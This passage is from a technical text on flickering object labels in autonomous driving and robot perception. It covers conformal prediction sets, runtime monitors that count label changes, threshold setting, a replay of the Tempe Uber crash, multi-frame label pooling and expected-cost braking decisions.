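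### Conformal prediction sets

A system can report a set of labels instead of one label with a confidence score. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 90%, even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

Suppose a tester has 99 photographs with known labels. For each one, the tester subtracts the probability the model gave to the correct label from 1. A correct label with a probability of 0.9 therefore gets an error score of 0.1. The tester sorts the 99 scores and picks the one at this position, rounding up:

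position = (n + 1) × (1 − α)

Here n is the number of photographs and α is the error rate the tester will accept. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the position is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.60, the set for a new photograph includes every label whose probability is at least 0.40.

| Probability of "bicycle" | Probability of "vehicle" | Label | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.45 | bicycle | bicycle, vehicle |
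| 0.45 | 0.48 | vehicle | bicycle, vehicle |
| 0.93 | 0.05 | bicycle | bicycle |
| 0.42 | 0.38 | bicycle | bicycle |

In the first two rows, the label flips but the set stays the same, and its two labels show that the choice is unsettled. In the last row, the set changes too because "vehicle" has dropped just below 0.40, although the model is hardly more certain. If no label reaches 0.40, the set is empty.

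The guarantee follows from how the error scores rank. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the 99 others, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at most a 10% chance of being among the ten largest. This requires the photographs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change how likely the data are. A new photograph taken at night would break this condition if the other 99 were taken during the day.

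Consecutive video frames break it as well. If a model gives the correct label a low probability in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, because the frames look almost the same. Ninety-nine frames of one bicycle provide little information about other bicycles, so a threshold based on them could be far too low.

When the threshold is set from one frame of each of 99 separate objects, the guarantee covers only one randomly chosen frame of a new object. For example, the sets might contain the right label in every frame for 90 objects out of 100 and in no frame for the other ten. The overall rate would still be 90%, but a planner that waited for more frames of one of those ten would get a set without the right label every time.

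A tester who wants a guarantee for a whole track can use tracks as the unit. Each of the 99 tracks gets the error score of its worst frame, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. The resulting sets contain the right label in every frame of at least 90% of new tracks, provided the tracks come from similar conditions and have similar lengths. This method raises the error threshold, which makes the sets larger and less useful for choosing an action.

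Kalita and Singh use the same method to predict flips directly. They apply all the perturbations to each image in an unlabelled set and record √2 times the largest change in the logits. With 99 images and an accepted error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these values. If a new image's margin is above the threshold, they certify that its label will not flip, without any further runs. At most 5% of all images should be certified and then flip, and this limit held in all 84 of their test runs.

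However, the 5% is a share of all images. If only 10% of images have a large enough margin to receive a certificate, up to half of the certified labels could flip without breaking the guarantee. A tester should report how many images received a certificate and what share of their labels flipped.

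## Raising a flag while the system runs

Low confidence can warn that a label is about to flip, but confident labels flip too. A runtime monitor can also check the labels the system has already given an object. If a car's detector has labelled one object a bicycle, then a vehicle, then a bicycle again within half a second, the monitor can raise a flag without identifying the object or using anything inside the network.

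### Counting label changes

The simplest monitor works in five steps.

1. Link the detections of each object by position, movement or appearance, without using their labels.
2. Store each object's labels from the last second or two, with the time of each.
3. After every frame, count the label changes in that period that matter to the planner.
4. Compare the count with a threshold.
5. If the count reaches the threshold, send the planner a flag that gives the object's identity, its recent labels and the time of the last change.

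The monitor has to keep an object's history when the object's label changes. Uber's system stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, and a monitor that dropped its history in the same way would have no label changes to count. As in the video tests, the labels should come straight from the detector, before any smoothing.

Step 3 starts with changes between incompatible labels, but a monitor that compares only consecutive labels will miss some of them. For example, if an object's label goes from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle", the two incompatible labels are never consecutive. The monitor should therefore compare each known label with the previous known one. It should also count changes to and from "other" if the planner treats unknown objects differently.

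In the ten-frame example from the video tests, the labels began bicycle, bicycle, vehicle, bicycle. With a threshold of two changes within one second, the monitor raises a flag at the fourth frame, a tenth of a second after the first wrong label. The fourth label, "bicycle", is correct. A flag therefore shows that the object's label has changed repeatedly in the recent past and does not imply that the current label is wrong.

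A threshold of one change would also catch a label that switches once and stays wrong, but it would flag every person who gets on a bicycle. No threshold can catch a label that is wrong from the start and never changes.

### Model assertions

Kang and colleagues turned checks of this kind into a general tool. In ordinary programming, an assertion reports an error when a condition that should always hold is false. A model assertion is a short function that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where 0 means it found no problem.

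To check consistency, the developer supplies a function that gives each output an identifier, a function that lists the attributes that should stay constant for that identifier, and a time T. The software then generates assertions that report an error if an attribute differs between outputs with the same identifier, or if an identifier makes more than one transition within T seconds, for example by disappearing and coming back.

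The identifier determines how strict the check is. If the identifier is the tracked object and the label is an attribute, a bicycle that becomes a cyclist breaks the rule. For heart recordings, Kang and colleagues used the label itself as the identifier and set T to 30 seconds. That assertion allowed a single change of rhythm but fired when the label went from A to B and back to A within 30 seconds. In a street scene, the identifier could combine the object with its label, and T might be a second or two.

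To measure precision, the researchers checked by hand 50 random cases in which each assertion had fired. Between 88% and 100% were real model errors, depending on the assertion. The heart-rhythm check was right in all 50 cases. In traffic video, a check for vehicles that briefly vanished was right 96% of the time, and a check for vehicles that briefly appeared was right 88% of the time. The false alarms from these two checks came from mistakes in linking detections, so better tracking would have prevented them.

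None of the evaluated video checks counted label changes, so the heart-rhythm result is the closest evidence for flips. Even with 50 correct firings out of 50, an assertion's true precision could still be about 94%, and precision does not measure how many errors the assertion missed.

The assertions found errors that a confidence threshold would have let through. Some of the errors in the traffic video had higher confidence than 94% of the detector's boxes. When a vehicle's box disappeared, Kang and colleagues used the average confidence of the boxes around the gap.

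Checks like these need enough frames per second. Kang and colleagues did not use the check for vanishing vehicles on a driving dataset with only two frames per second, because too much could happen between frames.

Flagged frames are also useful for training. Retraining the traffic detector on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the check for vanishing vehicles, raised its average precision from 34.4 to 49.9. The software filled in the corrections, so the retraining needed no new human annotation.

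### Rules in temporal logic

A team with dozens of rules may want a notation that gives each one an exact meaning. Temporal logic does this by adding terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, developed a version for perception called Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic. One of their rules requires a system to give each new object a label within one second and then keep that label until the object disappears. The part about keeping the label is essentially:

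□ ∀Id₁@x. (C(Id₁) > 0 ⇒ □ ∀Id₂. ((F − x ≥ 1 ∧ Id₂ = Id₁) ⇒ C(Id₂) = C(Id₁)))

Here □ means "in this frame and every later one", ∀ means "for every object", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "if … then". C is the object's label as a number, with 0 meaning no label yet. The monitor stores a frame number as x, and F is the current frame number, so F − x ≥ 1 means "at least one frame later". In words, once an object has a label, every later detection with the same identity must have the same label.

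Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied the rule to six frames from a driving video, 0.04 seconds apart. The labels for one object were cyclist, cyclist, pedestrian, cyclist, pedestrian, cyclist, so the object broke the rule at the third frame. The last two changes look like tracking errors, because the object's box in the fifth frame is only half as wide as before and fits a neighbouring "pedestrian" box from the previous frame much better. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assigned the object identities by hand and warn that some are wrong. If so, a monitor that counted all four changes would have made this detector look twice as unstable as it was.

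A person who mounts a bicycle also breaks the strict rule. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest a looser one that requires the right label in at least four frames out of five. A live monitor cannot check which label is right, but it can require at least four of the last five labels to agree. This rule would tolerate one stray label, and a lasting change from "bicycle" to "cyclist" would break it for only two frames.

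All these rules depend on reliable object identities. Where a system has none, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest comparing objects whose boxes overlap and whose labels match. But this method can't detect label changes, because it only compares objects with the same label.

Their software checks recordings, whereas *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor that checks similar rules while a system runs. The monitor stores as many past frames as a rule needs. If a rule also refers to later frames, the monitor has to wait for them, which delays the flag.

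One PerceMon rule applies to objects that are well inside the image and have a confidence above 0.8. It requires each of them to have been present in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. Leaving out objects near the edges avoids false alarms when something moves out of view. The rule doesn't check labels, but a developer could catch flips by also requiring the object's label to be the same in both frames.

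In a driving simulator, checking this rule took an average of 7 microseconds per frame with two objects, 14 with five and 540 with ten. Even 540 microseconds is short compared with the 33 milliseconds between frames at thirty frames per second. But the time grows exponentially with the number of objects that a rule compares at once. A simple counter for each track avoids this growth. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured only computing time, not how many errors the rules would catch.

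### Monitors that read activations or actions

A label monitor counts label changes, so it cannot raise a flag until one occurs. Other monitors read the system's planned actions or the network's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute before producing a label.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors the activations of a lidar detector. It reduces each channel in selected layers to five statistics, including the mean and the maximum. A small network takes these statistics from four successive frames, covering 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability that the detector has missed an object in the road ahead. An object counts as missed if the detector put no box with the right label within three metres of it, so a mislabelled bicycle can count as missed even if the detector located it.

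Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704, which is still weak. The table shows how many false alarms TRIM raises at different settings.

| Frames with a missed object that TRIM flags | Other frames that TRIM flags |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

About 15% of the test frames had a missed object, so at the 80% setting, 1,000 frames would produce about 122 correct flags and 425 false ones. The detector's own confidence did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with errors tend to contain more objects and therefore have a higher top score.

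TRIM adds little computing time. Its final stage takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to collect and summarise the activations. But it flags a whole frame without identifying the object, and Yatbaz and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to other evidence.

Sentinel, a monitor for robots, looks for wavering actions. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, explains how it works. The robot plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first few and plans again, so successive plans overlap in time. If one plan passes an obstacle on the left and the next passes it on the right, the robot is wavering. The robot's control program chooses its plans partly at random, so two single plans can differ by chance. Sentinel therefore draws many plans at each step and adds up the differences between successive sets:

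wavering score = Σᵢ D(Pᵢ, Pᵢ₊₁)

Here Pᵢ is the set of plans sampled at step i, and D is a statistical distance between two sets, measured over the period both cover. Sentinel raises a flag when the score exceeds a threshold taken from successful runs.

In a simulated task where two robots closed a box, the best version of this score classified 96% of runs correctly. But it caught only 44% of failures in which robots did not waver, such as confidently putting an object in the wrong place. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the robot is making progress. The combination caught 93% of those failures, but false alarms rose by 7%. With a real robot pushing a chair, it caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

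Those flags came 9.6 seconds into a run on average, which is far too slow for a car about to hit someone. An action monitor would also have had little to detect in Tempe until 1.5 seconds before impact, because the earlier label changes did not alter what the car was doing.

Some newer driving models turn camera images directly into a written explanation and a planned path, so there may be no object labels to count. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested whether a monitor could compare the explanation with the path instead. They collected 150 examples from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA, and judged 100 of the explanations reliable. In 26 of those 100, the path did not match the explanation. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

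The best monitor described the path relative to the lanes on a map, so that following a curve did not look like changing lanes. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of mismatches caught, was between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on which language model judged the match. With only raw path coordinates, the scores were between 0.56 and 0.62. False alarms were still common, and the check is hard to interpret when the explanation is wrong, as it was in a third of the examples.

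| Monitor | What it reads | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label counter | Labels of each tracked object | Repeated changes of one object's label | Silent when a wrong label stays the same |
| TRIM | Activations of the detector | Missed or mislabelled objects, even without a flip | Many false alarms, and no indication of which object |
| Sentinel's wavering score | Planned actions | Indecision from any cause | Silent until the plans change |
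| Explanation check | Written explanation and planned path | Paths that contradict the explanation | Misses unsafe paths that match it |

A counter is the most direct way to detect label flips, and it is the only monitor in the table that identifies a particular object. Activation monitors could catch some of the consistent errors that a counter misses, but TRIM raises false alarms too often to be used alone to trigger braking.

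### Setting the threshold

A team can set the threshold from recordings of normal operation. Robotics researchers often compute the monitor's score throughout each recorded run, note the highest value, and choose a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the 90th percentile. If the recordings are all of normal runs, about one in ten new normal runs will then trigger a false alarm.

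A label counter's score is the number of label changes in the last 1.5 seconds. Suppose a team has 1,000 tracks in which reviewers found no labelling problem, and each track's highest score is 0 in 900 tracks, 1 in 85, 2 in 12 and 3 in the other three. A threshold of two changes would flag 15 tracks, or 1.5%, while a threshold of three would flag only three.

As with conformal prediction for whole tracks, the limit on false alarms holds only while new tracks resemble the recorded ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that hardware wear and sensor drift can break such a guarantee, so a team should recheck its threshold as its equipment ages.

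*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that a single threshold for the whole run is simple but conservative. Scores can rise and fall naturally during a task, so *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that changes over time. At each moment, it equals the average score in successful runs plus a margin. For a car, setting a threshold for each distance range may work better than varying it over time, because a bicycle 100 metres away covers few pixels and its label may change more often than that of a bicycle at 20 metres.

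The team can use normal recordings to limit false alarms, but not to learn how many cases the monitor misses. Agia notes that a guarantee of catching failures would require recordings of failures too. The team therefore needs tracks in which reviewers found an unsettled label. It can run the monitor on these tracks, count how many the monitor misses, and measure the delay between the first label change and the flag.

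Detection delay can mislead when reported alone. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* averages delay only over the failures a monitor catches, and warns that a monitor can score well on it by flagging almost nothing or by flagging everything immediately. A team should compare missed cases, delay and false alarms together, as in this made-up example.

| Changes needed within 1.5 s | Unsettled tracks missed | Typical delay | False-flag chance per track-second |
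|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | None | 2% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.4 s | 0.1% |
| 3 | 35% | 0.9 s | 0.01% |

### How small error rates add up

A track-second is one second of following one object. A false-flag chance of 0.1% per track-second sounds low, but a car in a city may follow 50 objects at once:

50 tracks × 3,600 seconds × 0.001 = 180 false flags per hour

That is one false flag every 20 seconds. A threshold of one change would produce 3,600 false flags an hour, and a threshold of three would produce 18. A rate of one an hour would require the chance of a false flag per track-second to be about 1 in 180,000. Three hours of normal driving with 50 tracks and no false flags would support that figure with 95% confidence, if false flags occur independently.

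The monitor can raise fewer false flags by ignoring objects that the car is not about to meet. If only five of the 50 tracks are relevant, 180 false flags an hour become 18. Distance and position on the road are safer criteria for relevance than the predicted path, which may depend on the unsettled label. In Tempe, the system placed the pedestrian outside the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact, so a monitor that relied on its predictions would have ignored her until then.

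Too many false alarms can also lead engineers to weaken the system's response to them, as Uber did with its one-second braking delay. After Uber removed the delay, it told the NTSB that unnecessary hard braking had not increased, though by then its cars drove no faster than 25 mph.

### Replaying the Tempe crash

The labels recorded in Tempe show how much the choice of rule can matter. Consider two simple ones:

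- **Two-change rule:** raise a flag after two label changes of any kind within 1.5 seconds.
- **Known-label rule:** raise a flag when the label changes from one known category to another that is incompatible with it, ignoring "other".

The label changed from "vehicle" to "other" 5.2 seconds before impact and back to "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds. These changes were one second apart, so the two-change rule fires at 4.2 seconds. The known-label rule ignores both changes and the later alternation between the same two labels. It fires at 2.6 seconds, when the label became "bicycle".

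According to the NTSB, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, travelling at 44.8 mph, or about 20 metres per second.

- At 4.2 seconds: 74 + 0.3 × 20 = 80 metres
- At 2.6 seconds: 74 − 1.3 × 20 = 48 metres

Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by at most 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach. The stopping distance has two parts:

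- While braking builds up, the car travels 20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ / 6 = 25.7 metres and slows by 5 × 1.4² / 2 = 4.9 metres per second.
- From the remaining 15.1 metres per second, it needs another 15.1² / (2 × 7) = 16.3 metres.

The total is 42 metres. A one-second delay before braking adds 20 metres, which makes 62.

| Rule | Distance when it fires | Braking at once (42 m) | Braking after one second (62 m) |
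|---|---|---|---|
| Two-change rule | 80 m | Stops with 38 m to spare | Stops with 18 m to spare |
| Known-label rule | 48 m | Stops with 6 m to spare | 14 m too late |

Both rules leave the car enough room to stop if it brakes at once, but only the two-change rule still does with the one-second delay that Uber had built in. The known-label rule allows a delay of only about 0.3 seconds, and processing the flag would use up some of that. Under the known-label rule with the full one-second delay, the car would have reached the point of impact at roughly 30 mph instead of 39.

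The calculation assumes that the car brakes as hard as its software allows whenever it receives a flag, which would be a poor response to 180 false flags an hour. But it also requires the car to stop completely, whereas in most of Volvo's simulations slowing down gave the pedestrian enough time to walk clear.

The replay also assumes that the monitor links all the detections correctly. At 5.2 seconds, Uber's system treated the lidar detection as a new object instead of connecting it to the "vehicle" that radar had already found. A monitor that relied on the car's own object identities could therefore have missed the first change. It would then have counted the change at 4.2 seconds as the first and raised a flag at the second, at about 3.8 seconds, when the label began to alternate. The car was then 72 metres away, still far enough to stop after a one-second delay. But if the system had given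 the object a new identity at every label change, the monitor would never have raised a flag.

Both rules were easy to choose because the label record was already known. With a window of 0.9 seconds instead of 1.5, the two-change rule would have missed the pair of changes at 5.2 and 4.2 seconds. One crash also gives no information about false flags, and the two-change rule may raise many, since distant objects could often switch between "other" and a known label as the car approaches. Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. A team would need recordings of ordinary trips like those to count the false flags. It should also settle on a rule before replaying a crash that it did not use to choose the rule.

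## Choosing what the system does with an unsettled label

When a monitor flags the bicycle at the kerb, the system has to decide what to report to the planner and how the car should drive until the label settles. Reporting the latest label is simplest, but it passes every flip on to the planner. The alternatives combine several frames and can produce different labels for the same object.

### Combining labels from several frames

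Suppose a detector whose only labels are "bicycle" and "vehicle" gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.05 in the third of five frames and 0.55 in the other four.

| What the system reports | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latest label | Use only the newest frame | Bicycle, 55% |
| Majority vote | Count the frames with each label | Bicycle, 80% |
| Average | Take the mean probability of each label | Vehicle, 55% |
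| Bayes' rule | Multiply each label's probabilities, then rescale so that they add up to 1 | Vehicle, 89% |
| Geometric mean | Multiply, take the fifth root, then rescale | Vehicle, 61% |
| Stored evidence | Keep all five pairs of probabilities | No label yet |

A vote ignores confidence, so the label from the four weak frames wins. The three methods that use the probabilities choose the label from the one confident frame, and Bayes' rule gives that frame the most influence. Their choice is right if a van moved aside in the third frame and gave the camera its only clear view, but wrong if a reflection caused the detector to misidentify the object. *Robust Fusion for Bayesian Semantic Mapping* (2023) addresses the second case by flattening extreme probabilities and giving less weight to frames where the network itself is uncertain.

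### Why similar frames make Bayes' rule overconfident

If every label is equally likely at the start, the usual form of Bayes' rule for combining frames is:

P(k) = (1/Z) Πₜ pₜₖ

Here pₜₖ is the probability of label k in frame t, and Z makes the results add up to 1. Suppose the detector gives "bicycle" 0.7 and "vehicle" 0.3 in each of five frames. The products are 0.7⁵ = 0.168 and 0.3⁵ = 0.0024, so the combined probability of "bicycle" is 0.168 / (0.168 + 0.0024), or 98.6%.

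This calculation assumes that the frames are independent, meaning that an error in one frame doesn't make an error in the next more likely. Five near-identical frames contain hardly more information than one, so the probability should stay at about 70%. Most real cases fall between fully independent and near-identical frames.

| Independent frames that the five are worth | Probability of "bicycle" |
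|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 5 | 98.6% |

At thirty frames per second, five frames cover a sixth of a second, and a parked bicycle looks almost the same in all of them. Combining such similar frames as if they were independent can turn a slight preference for a label into high confidence. *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping* (Marques, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that assigns a label 51% in each of 50 nearby views, which Bayes' rule turns into 88%.

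Calibrating the model on single images helps little. Marques and colleagues used 21 indoor scenes to choose temperatures for two models, then applied Bayes' rule to build labelled 3D maps of 100 other scenes. They measured calibration error by weighting every category equally.

| Model | Temperature chosen to suit | Error on single images | Error in the combined map |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | No scaling | 0.124 | 0.451 |
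| SegFormer | Single images | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| SegFormer | The combined map | 0.546 | 0.176 |
| ESANet | No scaling | 0.187 | 0.292 |
| ESANet | Single images | 0.159 | 0.294 |
| ESANet | The combined map | 0.656 | 0.177 |

Choosing the temperature to suit the map worked much better, because dividing every frame's logits by T has the same effect as taking the T-th root of the product. A temperature of 5 therefore brings the combined confidence of the five frames at 0.7 back to 0.7. But a single temperature cannot suit both an object seen in five frames and one seen in 500. It also makes the confidence for single images unreliable, so a system that uses both the map and single images needs two sets of scores.

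Another remedy is to ignore frames that add nothing new. *Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking* (2020) describes a lidar tracker that updates an object's label only when the object's shape or number of lidar points has changed enough. Once its confidence in the label is high enough, the tracker keeps that label permanently and stops classifying the object. This saves computing time, but an object already labeled "bicycle" would keep that label after a person got on it.

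*OVI-MAP* (Deng, Tombari and colleagues, 2026) records the directions from which a camera has seen each object and collects label evidence only when a view shows enough new surface. The system maps indoor scenes, where the camera can move around a chair. When a car approaches a bicycle from behind, its camera may see the same side for several seconds, so the system would have little new evidence.

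Several cameras can also repeat the same evidence. *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two similar forward views indicate a safe road and a third view shows a cyclist. If the system counts the forward views as independent, they can outweigh the only view that shows the cyclist.

Their method gives less weight to views that produce similar evidence. When they made the views strongly correlated, its accuracy fell by 3.4%, compared with 7.5% to 35.7% for representative alternatives. However, two cameras may produce similar evidence because both have a good view of the object. Reducing their weight then gives a third camera more influence, even if its label is wrong.

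### What pooling did for wildlife labels

Despite these problems, combining frames often improves accuracy. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (May 2026) tested this on three video collections. The researchers imitated motion-triggered cameras by taking bursts of four frames, one second apart. They tracked each animal through a burst and multiplied its species probabilities across the frames, as in Bayes' rule. The table shows the results for a simple tracker that links boxes by their centre positions.

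| Collection | Accuracy, single frames | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, multiplied probabilities | Macro F1, single frames | Macro F1, multiplied probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimalTrack | 45.2% | 48.8% | 51.4% | 11.9 | 16.9 |
| MammAlps | 77.2% | 79.4% | 81.9% | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| SA-FARI | 22.3% | 23.2% | 23.5% | 15.9 | 20.9 |

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. It rose by 5.0, 1.4 and 5.0 points. The study's conclusion lists macro F1 gains of up to 5%, 3.1% and 2%, but its tables show these are gains in weighted F1, which gives common species more influence.

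This tracker achieved the improvement while adding only about 1 millisecond to a process that took 1.2 seconds per sample. But the gains could be smaller for a detector that pools a fraction of a second of video, because neighbouring video frames differ less than frames taken a second apart.

The researchers' method gives each animal one label per burst, which removes flips within a burst whether or not the label is right. They did not measure label flips, and a lower flip rate would not have shown that the labels were more accurate. On SA-FARI, more than three-quarters of the labels were still wrong after pooling. The researchers warn that pooling can reinforce a classifier's existing biases, especially against rare species.

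### How smoothing hides a warning

In the ten-frame example from the video tests, the detector labelled a bicycle "bicycle" in six frames and "vehicle" in the other four, with four flips. If the system takes a majority vote over all frames so far and keeps the old label after a tie, it reports "bicycle" in all ten frames. Accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, but a planner or monitor that receives only this result can't tell that the detector's label was unstable.

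The system should therefore send the raw disagreement along with the pooled label. At ten frames per second, its message after the tenth frame could contain:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Pooled label | Bicycle |
| Frames supporting it | 6 of 10 |
| Main alternative | Vehicle, 4 of 10 |
| Label changes in the last second | 4 |
| Time since the last change | 0.1 seconds |

Smoothing also delays real changes. If a bicycle has been in view for 100 frames when a person mounts it, a vote over all frames needs 101 frames of "cyclist" before the label changes, which takes 3.4 seconds at 30 frames per second. A vote over the last five frames needs only three, or a tenth of a second, but three wrong labels in a row can also change the result.

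### Keeping the evidence instead of choosing a label

A system can also wait to choose a label until a task requires one. *OpenBelief-Nav* (Nguyen, Dao and colleagues, August 2026) describes a robot memory that works this way. A vision-language model names the objects in each camera image, and the memory stores every name with the image it came from. The memory links observations by position and appearance, so one object can keep conflicting names.

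The memory groups synonyms and adds up the support for each name. An observation counts for more if the object's outline is reliable and covers many 3D points. The share of support for name k is:

pₖ = (Vₖ + α) / (Σⱼ Vⱼ + αK)

Here Vₖ is the total support for name k, K is the number of names, and α is a small constant, set to 0.5, that keeps the shares of minority names from dropping to zero. If "bicycle" has a support of 6 and "scooter" has 3, their shares are 6.5/10 = 65% and 3.5/10 = 35%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that these shares are not calibrated probabilities.

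One study compared keeping all of an object's names with keeping only the best-supported one, using the same stored observations. In one test, the system labeled indoor scenes from a list of categories it received only after building its memory. Keeping all the names raised the average overlap between predicted and correct regions from 0.239 to 0.274 on one dataset and from 0.270 to 0.291 on another. A name with little support sometimes matched the new list better than the most common name did.

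Weighing all the possible names for an object did not help a simulated robot find what a user asked for. The robot succeeded in 58 of 78 trials when it weighed all the names and in 60 when it used only the best-supported one, a difference small enough to be chance. Keeping the evidence for the other names is most useful when a later task needs information that the top label leaves out. A self-driving car, for example, might need to know that there is a small probability that an object is a pedestrian.

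### What to do until the label settles

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the position and speed history | Whenever the tracker still follows the same object | A tracking error mixes two objects |
| Use a broader label | The possible labels share a safe response | The planner treats the broad label carelessly |
| Plan for every possible label | The list is short and one action is safe for all of them | The right label is missing from the list |
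| Look again | There is time, and a new view is available | The new view repeats the old one |
| Slow down | Lower speed makes every outcome less harmful | Traffic behind has to brake |
| Refuse to act | Doing nothing is safe | The task is not done |
| Ask a person | The system can wait safely for an answer | The answer comes too late |

A system can combine several of these responses. Keeping an object's history takes almost no extra resources, and it shows where the object has been and how fast it is moving, even when its label is unknown. Uber changed its system to do this after the Tempe crash.

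A broader label can be settled while the narrow ones are not. If "bicycle" has a probability of 0.48 and "vehicle" has 0.45, the probability of "bicycle or vehicle" is 0.93. The system can report "moving obstacle" and predict the path from the object's measured speed. Adding the narrow probabilities is safer than asking a vision-language model a separate, broader question, because these models' answers to broad and narrow questions often conflict. The planner also needs a sensible rule for the broad label, unlike Uber's rule that "other" objects stay still.

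Planning for every possible label means choosing an action that is safe whichever label is correct. If the object could be a vehicle driving along the next lane or a pedestrian crossing the road, the car has to leave room for both. A conformal set can supply the possible labels, but the planner should also consider labels that the detector has not given. In Tempe, the detector never gave the label "pedestrian". A planner could add that label whenever an object's size and speed fit a person on foot.

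Looking again helps most when the robot can change its view. *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) describes a robot that weighs the expected loss from deciding now against the effort of moving to a new viewpoint. Its model of the detector also allows for shared errors among observations made in the same surroundings.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a simpler approach on a humanoid robot. The robot walked to the object that best matched a request, checked whether enough of the object was visible, and looked once more if not. If the object turned out not to match, the robot tried the next candidate. After two failed candidates, it stopped and reported failure, a form of refusal.

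When the robot could try more than one candidate, it confirmed the right object in eight of ten cases, compared with six when it could try only one. Both versions succeeded in all five cases where the first candidate was correct. In the five cases with a confusing alternative, the number of successes rose from one to three. Ten cases are too few to estimate the benefit reliably. A moving car also has less freedom to try again.

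Slowing down gives a car more time for all the other responses. Under Uber's braking limits, slowing from 20 to 15 metres per second cuts the stopping distance from 42 metres to 26.

The system also needs a rule for returning to normal. For example, the planner could hold its lower speed until the raw label has stayed the same for 1.5 seconds, or until the car has passed the object. If a single steady frame were enough, a flickering label could make the car alternate between braking and accelerating.

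### Why a 5% chance can justify braking

The most likely label may not lead to the best action. The expected cost of an action multiplies its cost under each label by that label's probability, then adds up the results:

expected cost of action a = Σₖ pₖ × C(a, k)

Suppose an object in the road has a 95% chance of being an empty plastic bag and a 5% chance of being a pedestrian. The penalties below are made up, and they include the chance that hard braking causes a rear-end collision.

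| Action | Cost if it is a pedestrian | Cost if it is a bag | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1,000 | 0 | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 |
| Brake gently | 100 | 2 | 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 2 = 6.9 |
| Brake hard | 10 | 20 | 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 20 = 19.5 |

Gentle braking is the best choice, although the object is probably a bag. With these penalties, continuing is best only if the chance of a pedestrian is below about 0.2%, and hard braking is best above about 17%. The exact penalties are debatable, but a car that acts on the top label alone would continue whether the chance of a pedestrian was 5% or 49%.

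Pooling frames as if they were independent can undo this protection. Suppose five near-identical frames each give "pedestrian" a 5% probability. Combining them with Bayes' rule under that assumption lowers the probability to about 0.00004%, and continuing appears to be the best action. The repeated frames add almost no new information, so the probability should have stayed near 5%.

The same costs can be used to decide when to wait for another look. If the next view would settle the label and still leave time to stop, the car could brake hard for a pedestrian and continue for a bag. The expected cost would be 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, well below 6.9. But if the delay made a collision likely and raised the cost for a pedestrian to 500, the expected cost of waiting would be 25, so the car should brake gently while it looks again.

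### Needless braking and late handovers

An expected-loss calculation for one object leaves out how often the situation occurs. With 180 false flags an hour, as in the earlier example, even gentle braking would disrupt the whole drive. A team should therefore test the response on recordings of ordinary driving as well as near-crashes, and count the needless slowdowns.

Handing control to a person does not avoid this problem, and it takes time. In the Tempe replay, the two-change rule would have left someone 1.9 seconds to look up, understand the scene and start braking in time to stop. The known-label rule, which ignored "other", would have left 0.3 seconds. The real system alerted its operator only about 0.2 seconds before impact. A car should therefore start slowing by itself and ask for help only if it can wait safely for the answer.

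People who review alerts need a manageable number of them. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports what Baltimore City officials said in January 2026 about their schools' weapon scanners. About 30% of the 14,000 entries each morning triggered an alert, or roughly 4,200 a day, nearly all for harmless items such as laptops and drink containers. The scanners had found no weapons in the previous school year. Staff who check thousands of laptops may find it hard to treat the next alert as a possible gun.

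A low error rate per camera can still produce many false alerts across a large system. The neighbouring Baltimore County school district uses Omnilert software to search camera footage for guns. A lawyer suing the district told WMAR-2 News that the software produces 12 false positives a day (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*). A state investigation counted 9,500 cameras, so each camera would produce a false alert about every two years.

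### A cancelled alert that still brought the police

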